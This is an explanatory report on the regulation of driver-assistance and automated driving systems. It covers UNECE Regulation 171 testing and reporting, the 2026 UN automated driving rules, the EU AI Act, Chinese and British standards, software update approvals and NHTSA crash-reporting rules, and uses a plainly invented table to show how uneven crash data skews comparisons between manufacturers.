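Suppose a system stops for a stationary car on nine approaches and hits it on the tenth, when the sun is low. The manufacturer could argue that glare made the collision unavoidable for the system and that an attentive driver would have braked. It could not make a similar argument if the speed limit display disappeared.

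The strictest wording thus often applies to simple functions, while much of what learned components do is covered by the softer wording. The softer wording is reasonable because no detector is right every time, so an absolute requirement to avoid collisions would rule out every system. But it leaves a lot to the inspectors' judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same failure.

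The collision requirement also applies only once the system has detected a risk. If the system misses an object, a separate "shall" requirement applies, under which the system must be able to assess and respond to its surroundings as its function requires. What the function requires depends partly on the capabilities and limits the manufacturer declares.

### Track and road tests

For each listed scenario, such as a stationary car on a bend or a pedestrian crossing the road, the manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the system can avoid a collision without the driver's help. It gives one speed for braking at up to 5 m/s² and another for harder braking. A system that detects a stationary car 100 metres away and immediately brakes at 5 m/s² could declare about 114 km/h.

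The authority uses these declarations to choose the speeds and other conditions of the tests, which it must carry out or witness. It then varies the scenario, for instance by moving the target to one side, to check that the system does not suddenly behave differently. Tests on public roads follow. The manufacturer has to show in the audit that the car remains under safe control in conditions that nobody tests, such as heavy rain within the system's stated limits.

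The regulation contains one numerical pass mark. UNECE accepts that a system has a declared capability if it behaves as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests, and the manufacturer must document this. The authority must run each basic test at least twice. Two successes are weak evidence, because a system that fails half the time would pass both runs a quarter of the time. The authority's tests are more useful as a spot check on the manufacturer's larger set of results.

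### Reporting after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must tell the authority as soon as practical about any crash it learns of in which someone needed medical assistance or an airbag opened. This applies if the Level 2 system was on at the time of the crash or at any point in the previous five seconds. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system was involved. If a correction is needed, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries.

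The manufacturer also reports at least once a year on:

- crashes of this kind, and the distance driven with the system active
- how often the car started bringing itself to a stop because the driver did not respond
- how often the system switched itself off because of a fault or because it had exceeded its limits
- how much of the distance was driven with the speed set above the limit

Because the report includes distance, the authority can calculate rates. If the software changed significantly during the year, the manufacturer must also distinguish between results from before and after the change.

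The list does not include how often drivers brake or steer to correct the system, although a Level 2 car's safety depends on these corrections. The authority can ask for more data, but the manufacturer has to agree.

### The automated driving rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules do not cover assisted systems. They therefore require nothing new of a Level 2 car, however much of the driving it does. They are relevant here mainly because they make the safety case a legal requirement.

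The forum adopted the same text under two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, the text becomes UN Regulation 185, and members that apply it will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for it under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

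The United Nations (2026) notified the 1958 agreement's members of the regulation on 30 July, and they have until the end of January 2027 to object. An official quoted by CTV News expects the regulation to take effect that month.

Manufacturers will have four main obligations. The first is a safety management system like the one in Regulation 171, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor might pick a crash report and check that it reached the engineers responsible and led them to review the hazard analysis.

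The manufacturer must present a safety case to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety-related events and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. The cars need a data recorder so that investigators can reconstruct these events.

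Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these obligations than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, but Sidley finds no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Each manufacturer will therefore have to propose and defend its own measure of competent driving.

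Even basic definitions, such as that of a road user, are unsettled. In May, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The working group agreed to return to the question after the vote.

The European Commission has already suggested changes, including a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and more objective criteria for which events to report. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the Commission's October 2026 list. The recovery plan would address problems like the one in Phoenix, where two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup.

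### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including rules on training data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Lawmakers decided not to apply these requirements directly to cars, even to a pedestrian detector that controls the brakes, because the EU already had detailed vehicle legislation.

The EU AI Act amends two vehicle laws, the 2018 regulation on type approval and the 2019 regulation on general vehicle safety. The Commission must now take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes technical rules under these laws for AI that serves as a safety component. A future rule on automatic braking could, for example, require evidence that the training images include enough children and wheelchair users. Until the Commission adopts such rules, the Act adds little to what a carmaker has to show about a detector.

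In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and EU lawmakers negotiated the proposal in 2026. A delay has little direct effect on carmakers, because these requirements apply to them only through vehicle rules.

The UN forum has no regulation specifically for AI in cars either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of its working groups is collecting definitions and examples of how cars use AI and plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

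### China's mandatory standards

China will have binding rules for Level 2 systems from 1 January 2027, when the standard GB 47955-2026 takes effect. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 have such systems, and more than 30% have a version that follows a navigation route.

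China's safety standard for assisted driving covers basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and navigation-assisted systems, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). The requirements cover the system's functions, its communication with the driver, data recording and the manufacturer's safety processes. Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements* reports that the final draft combined safety design, testing and type approval in one framework.

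The Chinese standard also covers user training. UNECE requires manufacturers to provide educational material for drivers, but concedes in Regulation 171 that neither the regulation nor an authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it. Training could help, but many drivers in the 2018 test-track experiment failed to brake even though they knew about their system's limits.

A second standard, GB 39901-2025, makes automatic emergency braking compulsory on light vehicles from 1 January 2028. SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China* (2026) explains that GB 39901-2025 replaces a 2021 standard under which the equipment was optional, and sets common test methods. Both new standards are part of China's type-approval system, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026).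 China is not a member of the 1958 agreement, so a manufacturer with a European approval under Regulation 171 also needs a Chinese one.

### British rules

Great Britain runs its own type-approval scheme and belongs to the 1958 agreement. It did not adopt the EU law that made automatic emergency braking compulsory, and in January 2026 the government began consulting on whether to require the braking and other safety technologies in new cars.

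The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for cars that can drive themselves, and the government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. These cars must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. Level 2 cars, which a person must supervise, do not need this authorisation, but the Act allows the government to restrict advertising terms that could make buyers think these cars drive themselves.

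### Software updates and fresh approval

An approval applies to the system the authority examined, but manufacturers can later replace the software. UN Regulation 156 therefore requires them to have a software update management system. Before each update, the manufacturer must record which vehicles will receive it, assess whether it affects safety or any approved system, and ensure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle in a safe state.

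The regulation also uses identification numbers for software that matters to an approval, called R171SWIN for Level 2 systems. The manufacturer assigns a new number to any version that needs an extended or new approval, and an inspector can compare the number in a car with the approval records. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority.

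The United States has no equivalent rule. Such an identifier would have helped NHTSA find out which Teslas had the updated visibility monitor.

Whether an update needs a new approval depends on what it changes. A new menu colour does not affect the approved driving functions, so it doesn't need one. If an update alters the approved system, the manufacturer must notify the authority before using it. The authority can amend the records if harm is unlikely, extend the approval, ask for further tests, or require a new approval.

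Retraining a detector is a harder case, because it can change which pedestrians the detector misses while leaving every listed function the same. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether such a change matters. An identification number shows only that the software is different.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. If a city introduces a new kind of road marking, nothing prompts the authority to look again. Monitoring has to reveal the problem, and the yearly report may give only a vague hint of it. Suppose the system goes from switching itself off twice per 1,000 kilometres to three times. New road markings, a harsh winter or ageing cameras could each explain the rise, so the authority would need figures by place, season and vehicle age to tell them apart.

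Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes an EU-funded project that is developing such monitoring. It calls in-service safety assessment of driver assistance "conceptual, not yet operational" and notes that periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for these systems.

### The US Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, covers Level 2 systems and automated driving, but not emergency braking or cruise control in cars where no Level 2 system is in use.

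A manufacturer must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had at least one of these results:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag opened

The US limit is 30 seconds, compared with five seconds in UN Regulation 171. If a driver switches the system off ten seconds before a serious crash, the manufacturer has to report the crash in the United States but not under the UN regulation.

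Reports are due within five calendar days of the manufacturer learning of the crash, even if it has not verified the details. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. The order lasts three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

The 2025 amendment removed a requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away but none of the four results above occurred, so a drop in reports after June 2025 is not evidence that the systems have become safer. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the change and argues that NHTSA should have strengthened the programme. NHTSA says it has kept the reports that most often inform its investigations.

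NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that 43 manufacturers will file about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because they would create extra work for manufacturers.

### Why the reports cannot rank manufacturers

Manufacturers do not have to report how many cars they have sold or how far people drive them with the system on. In 2026, NHTSA refused to add a mileage requirement, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparison. The agency can still request mileage in an investigation, as it did from Tesla.

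Adjusting for mileage alone would not make the comparison fair, because some manufacturers learn of far more crashes than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. The following invented figures show the effect.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
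|---|---:|---:|
| Distance with the system on | 500 million miles | 100 million miles |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 40 |
| Share the manufacturer learns of | 95% | 50% |
| Crashes reported | 95 | 20 |
| Reported crashes per 100 million miles | 19 | 20 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 20 | 40 |

Manufacturer A files almost five times as many reports as manufacturer B, which makes B look safer. Dividing by mileage makes them look about equal, but B's cars crash twice as often as A's. Public statistics based on these reports can therefore penalise a manufacturer for having better data.

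Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the name or version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. Outsiders who cannot read the account often cannot tell whether the Level 2 car failed to detect an obstacle or was hit by another driver. They also cannot check whether an update changed the crash rate if the version is withheld.

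The reports are still useful for finding patterns. Several similar crashes at one junction can justify an investigation even if nobody knows the rate.

### Requirements for predictive maintenance

None of these regimes has a specific rule for predictive maintenance. A manufacturer can offer a service that warns owners of failing parts without showing a regulator how many failures it catches, how early it warns, or how often it is wrong.

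Some general rules apply indirectly to predictive maintenance. UN Regulation 171, for example, has requirements on sensor wear and faults, but a manufacturer can meet them without predicting either. The manufacturer's documents must also explain how an inspector can check the system's condition during periodic inspections, and which faults trigger a warning to the driver or workshop. If a manufacturer relies on a prediction to keep the system safe, it must justify this in the audit like any other part of its safety concept.

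In the United States, defect law applies to the part that fails. NHTSA can investigate a battery that catches fire whether or not software was supposed to predict it, and several manufacturers had to carry out new recalls after their diagnostic software missed faults. But these investigations and recalls happen only after failures on the road, and a predictive maintenance service that misses only ordinary breakdowns may never attract attention.

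In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which would not cover driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists maintenance and continuous monitoring among the possible topics. The UN forum's March 2026 agenda included a proposed regulation for on-board monitoring (EUR-Lex), but the proposal concerns a vehicle's environmental performance, not the prediction of dangerous faults.
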